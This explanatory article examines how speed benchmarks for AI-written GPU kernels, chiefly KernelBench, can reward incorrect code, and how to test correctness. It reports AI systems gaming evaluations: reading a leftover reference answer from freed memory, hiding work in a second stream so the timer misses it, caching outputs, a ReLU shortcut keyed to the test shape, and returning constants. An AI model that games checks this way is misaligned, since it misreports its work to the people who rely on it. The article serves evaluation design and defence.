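# Why speed benchmarks can reward incorrect code, and how to measure correctness alongside speed in AI-written optimisations

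## How speed benchmarks work and how wrong code can win them

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one operation, or a few fused together, on large arrays of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their running time in kernels that multiply matrices, normalise values or add up long rows of numbers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, roughly estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide.

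The arrays are tensors. A tensor can have any number of dimensions, and its shape lists its size along each one, such as 4096 by 1024. Its dtype is the number format of its elements. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. Halving the bits halves the data that the GPU has to move, and data movement often limits a kernel's speed, so switching from FP32 to a 16-bit dtype can make a kernel both faster and less accurate.

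The simplest useful kernel adds two vectors. The GPU starts many threads together, and each thread computes its own index *i* and adds element *i* of one vector to element *i* of the other. Threads come in blocks of a fixed size, so there are usually more threads than elements. In an example from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* post, the vectors have shape 1 by 128 and the block has 256 threads. A one-line check stops the 128 surplus threads from writing past the end of the output.

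Fast kernels are much harder to write, because the programmer has to plan which data sits in which kind of memory and keep thousands of threads busy. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer networks behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and moving it to NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs took two more years. Such delays are the main reason people ask AI systems to write kernels, and the KernelBench benchmark became the usual way to score their kernels.

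### One evaluation in KernelBench

KernelBench has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good programmer would fuse into one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. Each task consists of a reference implementation in PyTorch, the library many researchers use to write neural networks, and a function that generates inputs. The AI system has to return a candidate that does the same computation faster, typically with kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its GPUs.

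One Level 1 task multiplies a 256 by 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 by 256 matrix. The evaluation program first compiles the candidate, which gets nothing if compilation fails. The program then fills both matrices with random numbers, runs the reference and the candidate on them, and compares the two outputs, which have 65,536 elements each. It does this five times, with new values but the same shapes. After these checks, it does three warm-up runs, then 100 timed runs between two markers that the GPU timestamps as it reaches them. The candidate's time is the average of the 100 runs.

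The speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's. If the PyTorch version takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2×. A slow baseline therefore inflates every candidate's speedup. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) turned on a standard hardware mode for fast matrix arithmetic in the PyTorch baseline, and the baseline became more than 1.5 times faster on 24% of the problems.

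Ouyang and colleagues combine correctness and speed in a score they call fast_p, where *p* is a threshold that the user picks:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct candidate whose speedup exceeds *p*) ÷ (number of all tasks)

So fast_1 is the share of tasks where the candidate is correct and faster than the baseline, and fast_2 is the share where it is correct and more than twice as fast. When *p* is 0, speed doesn't count and the score is the share of correct candidates.

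The Stanford lab chose a fixed shape because it wanted fast specialised kernels, and it did not require them to work at other sizes. The choice of five inputs rests on a small experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, who tested 100 AI-written kernels on five random inputs and then on 100 inputs. Each kernel had the same outcome both times. Fifty passed every trial, 19 produced wrong values every time, and the rest failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape.

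That is decent evidence that 95 more draws of the same kind add little, but weak evidence that five draws are enough. The additional inputs had the same shape and distribution, so a kernel that fails only at other sizes or on other kinds of values would have passed all 100. The kernels also came from a period when models made crude mistakes. The best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was producing correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 Level 1 problems in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026). When most candidates run and look roughly right, the remaining errors are the ones a loose test is likely to miss.

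### How close is close enough

The comparison must allow small differences between outputs, because FP32 keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 in FP32 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding a second 1 gives the same result, but adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 16,777,218. GPU kernels split long sums among many threads and then combine the partial sums, so the results of two correct kernels that split the work differently will differ in the last digits. In the matrix task above, every element of the output is a sum of 131,072 products.

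KernelBench therefore accepts a candidate if every element of its output satisfies

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. Suppose both are 0.01. Where the reference value is 200, the candidate may be off by 2.01, almost all of it from the relative part. Where the reference value is 0.001, the candidate may be off by slightly more than 0.01, which is ten times the value itself, and an answer of zero passes.

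The size of the tolerance has changed, and sources that give different figures are usually describing different versions. The original release set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01, according to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's post. The later code sets them by dtype, and Agarwal and colleagues show that both are 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for FP16 and BF16. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that, of 2,638 AI-written kernels, the original check accepted 93.7% and the tighter one 84.6%. Zhang and colleagues chose a value in between, 0.001 for FP32. All of these are looser than the defaults of PyTorch's own testing function, which drisspg (2025) lists in a blog post. For FP32, those defaults are an absolute tolerance of 0.00001 and a relative tolerance of 0.0000013, meant to cover only rounding error.

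The Stanford lab set its loose 0.01 tolerance to allow other algorithms and lower precision, which can make code much faster. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) describes a search in which rewriting a convolution as an FP16 matrix multiplication cut its time from 7.54 to 3.46 milliseconds. The task was in FP32, but the 0.01 rule made this a valid optimisation. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 GPU problems, classes it as an exploit when a kernel computes in FP16 and converts the result back to FP32, and permits it only within tight tolerances. It sets those tolerances separately for each workload, by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance this requires. That seems the better method, because it ties the permitted error to the error the computation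 produces.

Agarwal and colleagues found a case in their own results where a loose absolute tolerance let an incorrect kernel pass. Softmax turns each row of a tensor into positive numbers that add up to 1. One KernelBench task applies it to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the correct outputs average about 0.0000025. The kernel cut each row into pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each piece separately. Its outputs averaged about 0.001, 384 times too large, and each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The check still accepted the kernel, with a speedup of 1.741×, because an error of 0.001 is well within the BF16 tolerance of 0.01. The researchers thought it was their best result for two days.

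### Why the fastest accepted program is suspect

Every benchmark of this kind has a correctness gate, a rule that gives a candidate no credit for speed unless it passes the correctness tests. fast_p counts only correct candidates, and *SOL-ExecBench* multiplies each task's score by 1 if the candidate passes and 0 if it fails. Developers also use this rule in training. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), the grading program compiles a kernel, checks that its output matches the reference to within 0.001, and measures its time only if both steps succeed. Any failure earns a reward of zero.

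A correctness gate stops the errors that its tests can detect. The benchmark then ranks the remaining candidates by speed alone. An undetected error often improves a candidate's rank, because the quickest way to shorten a computation is to leave part of it out.

Timing alone cannot distinguish a good optimisation that skips unnecessary work from incorrect code that skips necessary work. One KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal. The PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies everything, including the zeros. Several models wrote kernels that just scale each row by one number, which gave correct results more than 12 times faster. Agarwal and colleagues describe a correct kernel for triangular matrices that writes only 50.01% of its output, since the other half is zero anyway. They also describe a softmax kernel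 that scored 283× by skipping nearly all of the task, writing only 0.3% of its output.

Choosing the fastest of many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose 1% of a system's candidates are incorrect but pass the tests and run faster than any correct candidate. If the system submits its first attempt, it will submit one of these in about 1% of tasks. If it writes five candidates and keeps the fastest accepted one, the chance that the winner is incorrect is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 100 candidates it is 63%. These numbers assume that the candidates are independent, which attempts by one model are not, so the true figures will differ from task to task. But the risk will usually still grow with the number of candidates, because an undetected error that makes a program faster also makes it more likely to be selected.

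It is also unrealistic to tell developers to stop selecting among candidates. When Ouyang and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3 write 100 candidates per task instead of one, its fast_1 score on Level 2 rose from 4% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues keep the fastest correct candidate of five. Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang start each new round of their search from the fastest kernels of the previous one, so an undetected error could be passed on to later kernels.

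### What one false result does to an average

Benchmarks usually report one number for many tasks, and the averaging method determines how much a single false result can distort that number. For example, a candidate might be correct on nine of ten tasks and run each of them 1.2 times as fast as the baseline. On the tenth, it is wrong but passes the test, with a measured speedup of 100×.

| Summary of the ten results | Value |
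|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.1× |
| Geometric mean | 1.9× |
| Median | 1.2× |
| fast_1 | 100% |
| fast_2 | 10% |

The arithmetic mean adds the speedups and divides by ten, so the false result contributes 10 of the 11.1. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root. It suits ratios because a speedup of 2× and a slowdown to 0.5× cancel out. It also dampens extreme values, but the result of 1.9× is still far above what the nine correct kernels support. The size of the outlier doesn't affect the median. It doesn't affect the fast_p scores either once it exceeds the threshold, but they still count the wrong kernel as a success. A strict test would have put fast_1 at 90% and fast_2 at zero.

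In *CUDA-L1* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write fast CUDA code and tested it on all 250 KernelBench tasks. Their corrected results have an arithmetic mean speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×, less than half the mean. The largest speedup, 120×, contributes almost 0.5 of the 3.12. In *CudaForge* (2025), Zhang and colleagues examined the released code and reported that this speedup came from task 83 of Level 2, where the code contains no CUDA kernel at all. They exclude the task from their own evaluation as defective because its correct output is zero for every possible input.

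### Bugs, shortcuts and false timings

High scores that do not hold up have different causes, and the remedies differ too.

An honest bug is a mistake in code that attempts the whole task. The softmax kernel that worked on pieces of 1,024 numbers is probably one. It performs the right operation over the wrong range, and Agarwal and colleagues note that it arose without any training against the benchmark's check. Programmers have always made such mistakes, but a speed benchmark adds a reason to keep the faulty version.

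A shortcut fitted to the test gives the right answer only because of something peculiar to the test's inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written one for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test in their setup drew only non-negative numbers, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the kernel returned its input untouched whenever the shape matched the test's. It scored 374×. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Here the shape check shows that the model exploited the test, but often the code alone does not show whether a model did that or misunderstood the task. The distinction hardly matters to someone running the kernel on real data, and a test with more varied inputs can expose either fault.

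A timing can be false even when the output is entirely correct, because the program does all the work but the timer measures only part of it.

On a GPU, a timer can easily stop before the work it is meant to measure has finished. The CPU puts each kernel in a queue, which CUDA calls a stream, and carries on without waiting for the kernel to finish. KernelBench's original timer placed its start and stop markers in the main stream. If a candidate puts its work in a second stream, the GPU has nothing to run between the markers, so it reaches the stop marker almost at once and the recorded time is close to the time needed to launch the kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) describes the same trick and explains that the correctness check does not catch it because the delayed computation may have finished by the time the check reads the output.

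Li and colleagues found this in 82 of their model's 250 programs, and it had raised the overall speedup to 18×. An early version of their paper gave 17.7× as its main result. On the *CUDA-L1* page at Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, outside users questioned the measurements, and the developers replied that they had fixed the time synchronisation. The repaired timer waits for every stream to finish before it records the end. More test inputs or stricter output comparisons would not have caught the problem, because the error was in the timing.

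Other programs get false timings by postponing or reusing work. Li and colleagues show one that returns an object that looks like a tensor but computes its contents only when the correctness check reads them, after timing has ended. *SOL-ExecBench* reports programs that compute the answer once, store it, and return the stored copy in every timed run. Its evaluation program now gives each run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses, checks that outputs are ordinary tensors, and makes the GPU finish all outstanding work.

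Timings can also mislead when nobody has exploited the benchmark. Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds however little it computes, and on small inputs this overhead accounts for most of the measured time. The problem is reported in both *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained a model on KernelBench tasks, and *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's post announcing the revised benchmark. The revision enlarged the inputs, which increased the reference time for ReLU, for example, from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

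The same post recommends a check that needs no knowledge of the code. A GPU can do only so many operations and move only so many bytes per second, which sets a minimum time for any task. Multiplying two BF16 matrices of shape 4096 by 4096 takes about 137 billion operations. An NVIDIA H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion of them per second, so if a full multiplication appears to take less than 0.138 milliseconds, the code has skipped some of the work or done it outside the timed period. Agarwal and colleagues became suspicious of their 283× softmax kernel because no program could read and write that much data so fast. The faulty softmax kernel at 1.741× would pass this check because its speed was physically plausible.

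## The AI CUDA Engineer and other kernels that read leftover memory

A candidate can also pass a correctness test by returning an answer that another program has already computed. The best-known case involves the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to turn PyTorch code into faster CUDA kernels. The Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented it on 20 February 2025. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations. In the original abstract, Sakana claimed larger speedups of 381× for instance normalisation, which rescales each channel of an image to a standard mean and spread, and 147× for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which contain only zeros above the diagonal.

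*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes the search behind these figures. For each of the 250 KernelBench tasks, a language model first translates the PyTorch reference into a working kernel, using error messages to repair failed attempts. Several models then propose four new kernels in each of ten generations. Each prompt contains up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, sorted from slowest to fastest so that the models can infer what made the later ones faster. The system keeps the fastest of these 40 or so kernels. The search costs about $15 per task in model fees.

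Sakana released more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its tests, some of which later audits re-examined. The release let outside users check the claims at once, and they could not reproduce the speedups. A Twitter user, @main_horse, helped to find the reason. By 24 February the company had issued a statement, which Halfacree added to the article. In it, Sakana apologised and admitted that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It also mentioned other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The statement referred to "a number of cases" and a revised report by Lange, Prasad and colleagues to "a small percentage of cases", but neither gave a count. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* (2025), Ha told Nikkei Asia that preliminary corrected gains were closer to 10% to 100%,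 or 1.1× to 2×.

The revised report drops the two largest claims. It now gives a speedup of 4.13× for instance normalisation. For the triangular matrices, experiments with different search settings ended with speedups between 0.44× and 4.41×, so some kernels were slower than PyTorch. The median speedup over all 250 tasks is 1.34× in both versions, so readers could not have detected the problem from the median.

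Six days before Sakana's announcement, METR reported that it had removed one implausibly fast result from its own KernelBench study because the kernel had probably received memory that still held the reference implementation's answer. METR had also removed defective tasks. Lange, Prasad and colleagues cite METR's work but kept all 250 tasks for comparability, and relied on checking their top kernels over a range of inputs.

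### How a kernel can pass without computing anything

The exploit depends on how PyTorch manages memory. When a program no longer needs a tensor, PyTorch marks its block of memory as free without erasing the contents, then reuses the block for the next tensor of a suitable size. This is much quicker than requesting new memory from the GPU's driver. A program can create a new tensor full of zeros or an "empty" one, which still contains whatever was last stored in that memory. Kernels normally write to an empty tensor because they are supposed to overwrite every element, so filling it with zeros first would waste time.

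In the task with lower triangular matrices, the reference multiplies A by B and then sets everything above the diagonal to zero. According to porridgeraisin, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, the multiplication produces an intermediate tensor, and the second step writes the final output to another block of memory. The commenter explained that PyTorch then frees the intermediate tensor because the test keeps only the final output for the comparison.

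That intermediate tensor is identical to the correct answer, because the product of two lower triangular matrices is itself lower triangular and the second step changes nothing. If the matrices are 4096 by 4096 in FP32, a free 64 MiB block of memory now contains the complete solution.

The test then runs the candidate, which allocates an empty tensor of the same shape, and PyTorch reuses the block of memory it has just freed. If the candidate's kernel writes nothing, its output is the reference's result, left over in that memory. The difference is therefore zero, which passes at any tolerance, and the measured time is little more than the time to launch a kernel.

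Testing with more random inputs doesn't help, because the reference computes a new answer for each input and leaves a new copy in memory. A kernel that writes nothing would pass 100 trials as easily as five. The exploit also doesn't require a leftover intermediate tensor. Some test programs copy the reference's output to the CPU's memory and delete the GPU's copy before they run the candidate, which frees a block of GPU memory that still contains the full answer.

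This can also happen by accident. A kernel might fail to launch, or skip the last rows of its output because of an indexing error. If the output memory still holds the reference's results, the missing values will look correct, and the bug will stay hidden until someone uses the kernel in a program that hasn't just computed the same answer another way. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists kernels that do nothing and reuse the reference's memory among the common patterns of reward hacking on KernelBench.

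### Keeping the answer out of memory

The simplest defence is to run the candidate before the reference has computed the answer. Each trial also needs fresh input values, because if two trials share them, the second candidate run may reuse the memory where the first trial's reference left its result.

A test can also overwrite the free memory just before it calls the candidate, by creating a tensor of the same size as the output, filling it with NaN and freeing it. NaN ("not a number") is a special value that fails every comparison with a tolerance. If the candidate is then given this block for its output, every element it does not write counts as an error.

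Zeros would be a poor filler because they pass the check wherever the correct outputs are well below the absolute tolerance. In the 283× softmax kernel that Agarwal and colleagues found, each row added up to 0.0026 instead of 1. That is the expected total if 1,024 values are correct and the rest are zero. If the unwritten 99.7% of the output had contained NaN, the same check would have rejected the kernel at the same tolerance.

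Overwriting works only if the candidate receives the block that the test has filled. PyTorch may have other free blocks, and a candidate that allocates a slightly larger tensor could get one that contains an old answer. The test can avoid this by creating the output tensor itself, filling it with NaN and passing it to the candidate to write into. Doing this and running the candidate first adds one write per trial, which is a small overhead when it happens outside the timed runs.

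### What Sakana changed in robust-kbench

Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), describes a revised system and a new benchmark, robust-kbench. The researchers first ran the system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench and measured an average speedup of 3.13×, which fell to 1.49× when they excluded tasks they considered contaminated.

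They excluded 88 tasks, 19 from Level 1 and 69 from Level 2. If both averages are arithmetic means over every task, the excluded tasks had an average speedup of about 5.2×.

Lange, Sun and colleagues describe speedups of 50 to 120× on these tasks as fake, but the two example kernels they print return correct values and do not read leftover memory. One, with a 51× speedup, uses the row-scaling shortcut for diagonal matrices, which the PyTorch reference lacks. The other, with a 124× speedup, is for a task that applies softmax along a dimension of size 1, then tanh and multiplication by a fixed factor. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the output is the same constant for every input, and the kernel just writes that constant.

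Many tasks were excluded because of a weakness in the reference. Four numerical filters removed tasks whose outputs were too small or varied too little for a test to detect an error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, also checked for references that were inefficient or included redundant steps. About 60 of the 88 tasks are on the list only because of that model's judgement. The fall from 3.13× to 1.49× therefore shows how much of the average came from tasks with some defect, not how many kernels were wrong.

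Defective tasks also account for the large speedups that remained in the revised February report. Its abstract still reports speedups of 50× or more, and its tables list them for three tasks: the diagonal multiplication and two fused 3D convolutions. All three are on the later exclusion list. Closing the memory exploit did not remove these speedups because the benchmark itself allowed them.

In robust-kbench, a candidate has to pass with several shapes, weight initialisations and random seeds. For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the example configuration uses batches of 64 and 4, with 128 or 4,096 input features and 10 or 4,096 outputs. The absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.00001. The tasks come from networks that people use, including the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama. Some cover the backward pass, the part of training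 that computes how each weight should change, whereas KernelBench tests only the forward pass.

Testing with new shapes and seeds can expose a kernel that works at only one size or relies on particular weights. On its own, this would not stop a kernel from passing by reading leftover memory, because the reference run leaves a correct answer in memory each time. Whether the kernel passes still depends on the order of the runs or on what the output memory contains beforehand.

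Lange, Sun and colleagues also have language models read each proposed kernel before it runs. One verifier looks for compilation errors, one for memory errors and one for wrong numerical results, and only the four best-rated of every eight proposals are run on the GPU. In forward-pass tasks, this raised the share of tested kernels that were valid from 55–70% to 80–85%. But on a balanced set of 30 kernels, the verifier for numerical results was right only 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This verifier can save GPU time, but it is far too inaccurate to replace a test.

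Speedups on the new tasks are much smaller. On an H100, eleven of the twelve final kernels run at 0.91 to 3.93 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch. The twelfth, for layer normalisation, reaches 12.52 times. But it runs at only 0.18 times the speed of the code that PyTorch's own compiler produces for the same operation, so anyone already using the compiler would lose speed by switching to this kernel.

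### A 104× kernel that returned garbage

Leftover data can pass a test even when it is unrelated to the correct answer. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that scored 104.89× on a KernelBench task. The company's AI agent wrote it for AMD's MI300X GPU.

The task multiplies 128 rows of 16,384 numbers by a 16,384 by 16,384 weight matrix. It then applies dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, followed by softmax. The agent fused these steps into one kernel. Each block of threads handles one row and keeps the 16,384 intermediate results in shared memory, which is small, fast on-chip storage that all threads in the block can use.

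At four bytes each, these results occupy 65,536 bytes, exactly the MI300X's limit. Softmax also needs the largest value in the row and a sum over the row, so the kernel declares two more arrays of 32 numbers to collect them. Those arrays add 256 bytes and push the total over the limit, so the kernel read and wrote memory outside its allocation. ROCm 6, the version of AMD's GPU software that Wafer was using, accepted the launch without an error message. The kernel returned after 0.020 milliseconds with garbage output.

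Silent failures of this kind also occur outside AI-written code. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), a proposal for specifying exactly what a kernel must compute, cites a study of AI models on several makes of hardware. In that study, about 1,700 out-of-range memory accesses raised no error on AMD hardware, while NVIDIA and Intel hardware reported one.

Wafer attributes the garbage to the overflow, but the overflow alone doesn't explain the speed. The task needs about 34 billion multiplications and as many additions. A kernel with a wrong maximum or sum would still have to do all of them, and finishing in 0.020 milliseconds would take more than ten times the chip's peak rate for FP32 arithmetic. The time fits better with a kernel that stopped early or never ran, in which case the output was whatever the memory already contained.

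The garbage passed because the tolerance was far too large for softmax over such long rows. The correct outputs average about 0.00006, and Wafer's test allowed an absolute error of 0.001, about 16 times that average. Any output with small enough values would have passed.

The code looks more like an accidental bug, though Wafer presents the case as reward hacking. The code attempts every step of the task and exceeds the memory limit by 0.4%, possibly because the agent left two small arrays out of its count.

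### Comparing repeated runs bit for bit

The speedup itself made Wafer's team suspicious. They reran all their existing checks by hand, and the kernel passed again. It crashed immediately on the newer ROCm 7, because that version checks how much shared memory a kernel requests before starting it. Wafer decided to move its future evaluations to ROCm 7 but also wanted a check that would work on the older software.

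Wafer's test program already ran each kernel several times to detect work hidden in a second stream, the trick that had inflated the first CUDA-L1 results, but it compared only the running times and discarded the outputs. Wafer now keeps the outputs and requires them to be bit-for-bit identical when the inputs and random seed are the same. The contents of memory that a kernel doesn't control tend to change between runs, so the faulty kernel fails this check even on ROCm 6.4. The test also releases PyTorch's cache of freed memory between timed runs, which makes a kernel less likely to read the same leftover data twice.

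Such a check detects outputs that vary between runs, so it misses many wrong kernels. For example, a kernel that applies softmax to the wrong range of numbers will normally make the same error every time.

When a kernel writes nothing, as in the Sakana case, the result of the second run depends on how the test stores the first output. If the test keeps that output in place during the second run, PyTorch has to allocate a different block of memory, which will probably contain different values. If the test copies the output elsewhere and frees the original, the kernel may get the same block again and return an identical answer.

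The check also rejects some correct kernels. Many fast kernels let threads add their partial sums to a shared total as soon as they finish, using an operation called an atomic add. No addition is lost, but the order of additions varies from run to run, so the last digits of the total vary too. Veit gives atomic adds as the typical reason a kernel meets its numerical tolerance but fails a bitwise comparison.

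Veit also mentions kernels that choose among several internal configurations while running, since a different choice can change the order of the additions. A correct dropout kernel also gives different outputs by design, unless the test resets the random seed before each run.

Programmers can make a sum repeatable by fixing the order of its additions, but this can slow the code considerably. Veit cites a measurement on NVIDIA's H800 in which it reduced the throughput of FlashAttention-3's backward pass by up to 37.9%. A benchmark that requires identical outputs would therefore exclude some of the fastest correct kernels, and it might even reject the reference. In H100 tests that Veit cites, two standard PyTorch operations, scatter_reduce and index_add, varied between runs by about 3 and 5 parts per million.

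Those figures suggest a better rule for most tasks, which is to allow differences between runs of perhaps one part in 10,000 of the output's typical size. Differences caused by ordinary changes in the order of addition would usually pass, while those caused by leftover memory that changes between runs would usually fail. Someone could then inspect any kernel that fails, as Wafer's team did.

Wafer has since applied an even stricter rule in one of its own benchmarks. Wafer's *Introducing KernelArena* describes six tasks that use a 4-bit number format, with bitwise-exact correctness checks and an automatic code inspection before timing. Exact comparison is more reasonable there than in FP32 because each number has only 16 possible codes, so rounding removes most small differences. A correct kernel could still fail if a value is very close to a rounding boundary.

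## KernelBench tasks whose correct output could be guessed

Some KernelBench tasks had the same constant output every time, or one that varied by less than the tolerance. On these tasks, a kernel could pass the output comparison by writing a fixed number everywhere, without doing the computation or finding the answer in leftover memory.

METR looked for tasks whose correct output could be guessed when it re-evaluated KernelBench in February 2025. It gave most models 300 attempts per task and kept the fastest result, so an easy shortcut was likely to be found and kept. METR said it removed 45 of the 250 tasks, though the Stanford lab later put the number at 43.

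### METR's filters

One of METR's filters removed tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. A tensor of zeros would have passed these tasks, because the absolute tolerance was 0.01. This is a bigger problem than the one METR gave as its reason, that rounding errors probably dominate at that size, since FP32 has the same relative precision for small numbers as for large ones.

Another filter removed tasks whose outputs barely change with the random seed, because a program can pass them by returning an old result. Li and colleagues saw this while training CUDA-L1. Some of the model's programs stored each output under the memory address of its input, then returned the stored output when a new input arrived at the same address. The check should have rejected these outdated values, but a few passed because they differed from the correct ones by less than the tolerance.

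Averages over many random numbers are especially easy to predict. Suppose a task computes the mean squared error between two tensors, each with a million independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The expected result is 2, and the standard deviation from one seed to the next is only about 0.003. KernelBench's original tolerances allow an error of up to 0.03 when the reference value is 2, so a kernel that returns 2 without reading its inputs will pass practically every time.

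METR repaired some of these tasks by randomising the spread of the inputs as well. If their standard deviation is 1 in one trial and 2 in the next, the expected result changes from 2 to 8, so no constant output can match both. For some other tasks, METR varied the model's weights.

METR also removed tasks whose outputs were too uniform along one axis. If an output has 1,000 nearly identical rows, a kernel can compute one row and copy it 999 times. This filter is the most debatable. *KernelFoundry* (2026), which describes an evolutionary search for fast kernels, used the task list that Lange and colleagues had produced with similar filters, but called this criterion too strict. Its researchers had seen no problems with the kernels for such tasks, and noted that values along an axis of length 2 can naturally be close together. Three tasks are on Lange and colleagues' exclusion list only because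 of this criterion.

The filters also tended to remove expressions that simplify to a constant. METR's example is the mean of a softmax. For a row of *n* numbers, softmax computes

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

All *n* outputs have the same denominator, and their numerators add up to that denominator. The outputs therefore add up to 1:

mean(softmax(x)) = (1/n) · (softmax(x)₁ + … + softmax(x)ₙ) = 1/n

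For a row of 1,000 numbers, the correct result is 0.001 whatever the numbers are, so a kernel can write 0.001 without reading its input. With a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that writes zero also passes. A tighter tolerance would reject the zero but not the 0.001.

METR warned that some of the remaining tasks probably had flaws it had not noticed. It added that better weights or inputs could probably repair many of the tasks it had removed.

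### Three tasks whose answer is always zero

Zhang and colleagues found three Level 2 tasks, numbers 23, 80 and 83, whose PyTorch reference always returns zero. Task 80, for example, multiplies each input row by a weight matrix, takes the largest value in the resulting row, subtracts the row's mean and applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

Suppose the multiplication produces the row (3, 7, 5). Taking the maximum leaves a row with a single element, 7. The mean of that row is also 7, so the subtraction gives 0, and GELU(0) is 0. If *m* is the maximum, the whole task reduces to

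GELU(m − mean(m)) = GELU(m − m) = GELU(0) = 0

Task 83 replaces every positive number with zero and later does the same to every negative number. Task 23 applies group normalisation, which shifts each group of values so that its mean is zero, and then takes the mean of all the values.

Zhang and colleagues describe all three outputs as zero for any inputs and weights, which is not quite right for task 23. Its group normalisation has a learned scale and shift for each channel. PyTorch initialises these to 1 and 0, and the mean generally stops being zero once they change. Setting them to random values would make task 23 usable, but no similar change would help with tasks 80 and 83.

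GPT-5.5 recognised the pattern in all three tasks and returned zeros, with speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. These results alone would contribute 3.4 to an arithmetic mean over 100 Level 2 tasks. They would multiply a geometric mean by 1.14, compared with three results of 1×.

Zeros are the correct output in these tasks, so no choice of input values can expose a kernel that always returns zeros. The only remedy is to change or remove the tasks, and Zhang and colleagues removed all three.

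To look for others, they ran every reference on the standard input set and three altered versions of it, using three random seeds for each. Only these three tasks gave a constant output on all four sets. Testing on the standard inputs alone would have flagged more tasks, mostly deep Level 3 networks with untrained weights, whose outputs were too small to distinguish from rounding noise. The outputs of these networks varied once the inputs were rescaled.

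Automatic filters can also miss a task whose output is constant. In Lange and colleagues' lists, task 80 fails all four numerical filters, but task 83 fails none, although its output is always zero and should have failed every one. They excluded it only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified its reference as inefficient. Benchmark designers should therefore work through each task's algebra as well as run the filters.

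Tasks 18, 42 and 44 are harder to classify. They contain redundant steps, such as taking the mean of something already reduced to one number, and the best models achieved speedups of more than 10× by simplifying them. Lange and colleagues exclude all three. Zhang and colleagues keep them because the output still depends on the input, and *KernelFoundry* argues that an inefficient reference need not disqualify a task, since every candidate is compared with the same reference. Keeping them seems reasonable as a test of correctness. But a 10× speedup on these tasks mostly reflects algebra rather than skill at GPU programming, so reporting them separately would be clearer.

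### What KernelBench v0.1 changed

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab took METR's findings into account when it revised the benchmark in 2025. It repaired tasks where it could and replaced only those it found no way to fix.

In Level 1, the lab corrected loss functions that had extra dimensions or summed errors instead of averaging them. It also removed multiplications that shrank outputs to almost zero. It replaced two tasks, a product over many numbers and a loss based on cosine similarity.

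Many Level 2 tasks contained steps that cancelled each other out. For example, one kind of task averaged everything and then applied softmax to the single number left. Another enlarged an image and then shrank it again with pooling. The lab reordered such steps and restored missing layers so that the outputs would vary with the inputs.

The Level 3 changes affected recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state between steps. The old versions kept that state inside the model from one call to the next, so the correct output depended on earlier calls. In v0.1, the models take the state as an explicit input and return it as an output. METR had already made a similar fix.

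The lab deliberately kept some of the tasks METR had flagged because large reductions and redundant operations also occur in real networks, such as image classifiers, which reduce a whole image to a few scores. Some of these tasks also cover unusual cases that a kernel should handle. Removing them all would make the benchmark cleaner but less like the code people want to speed up. These are fair reasons to keep the operations, but they don't justify a tolerance larger than an operation's output.

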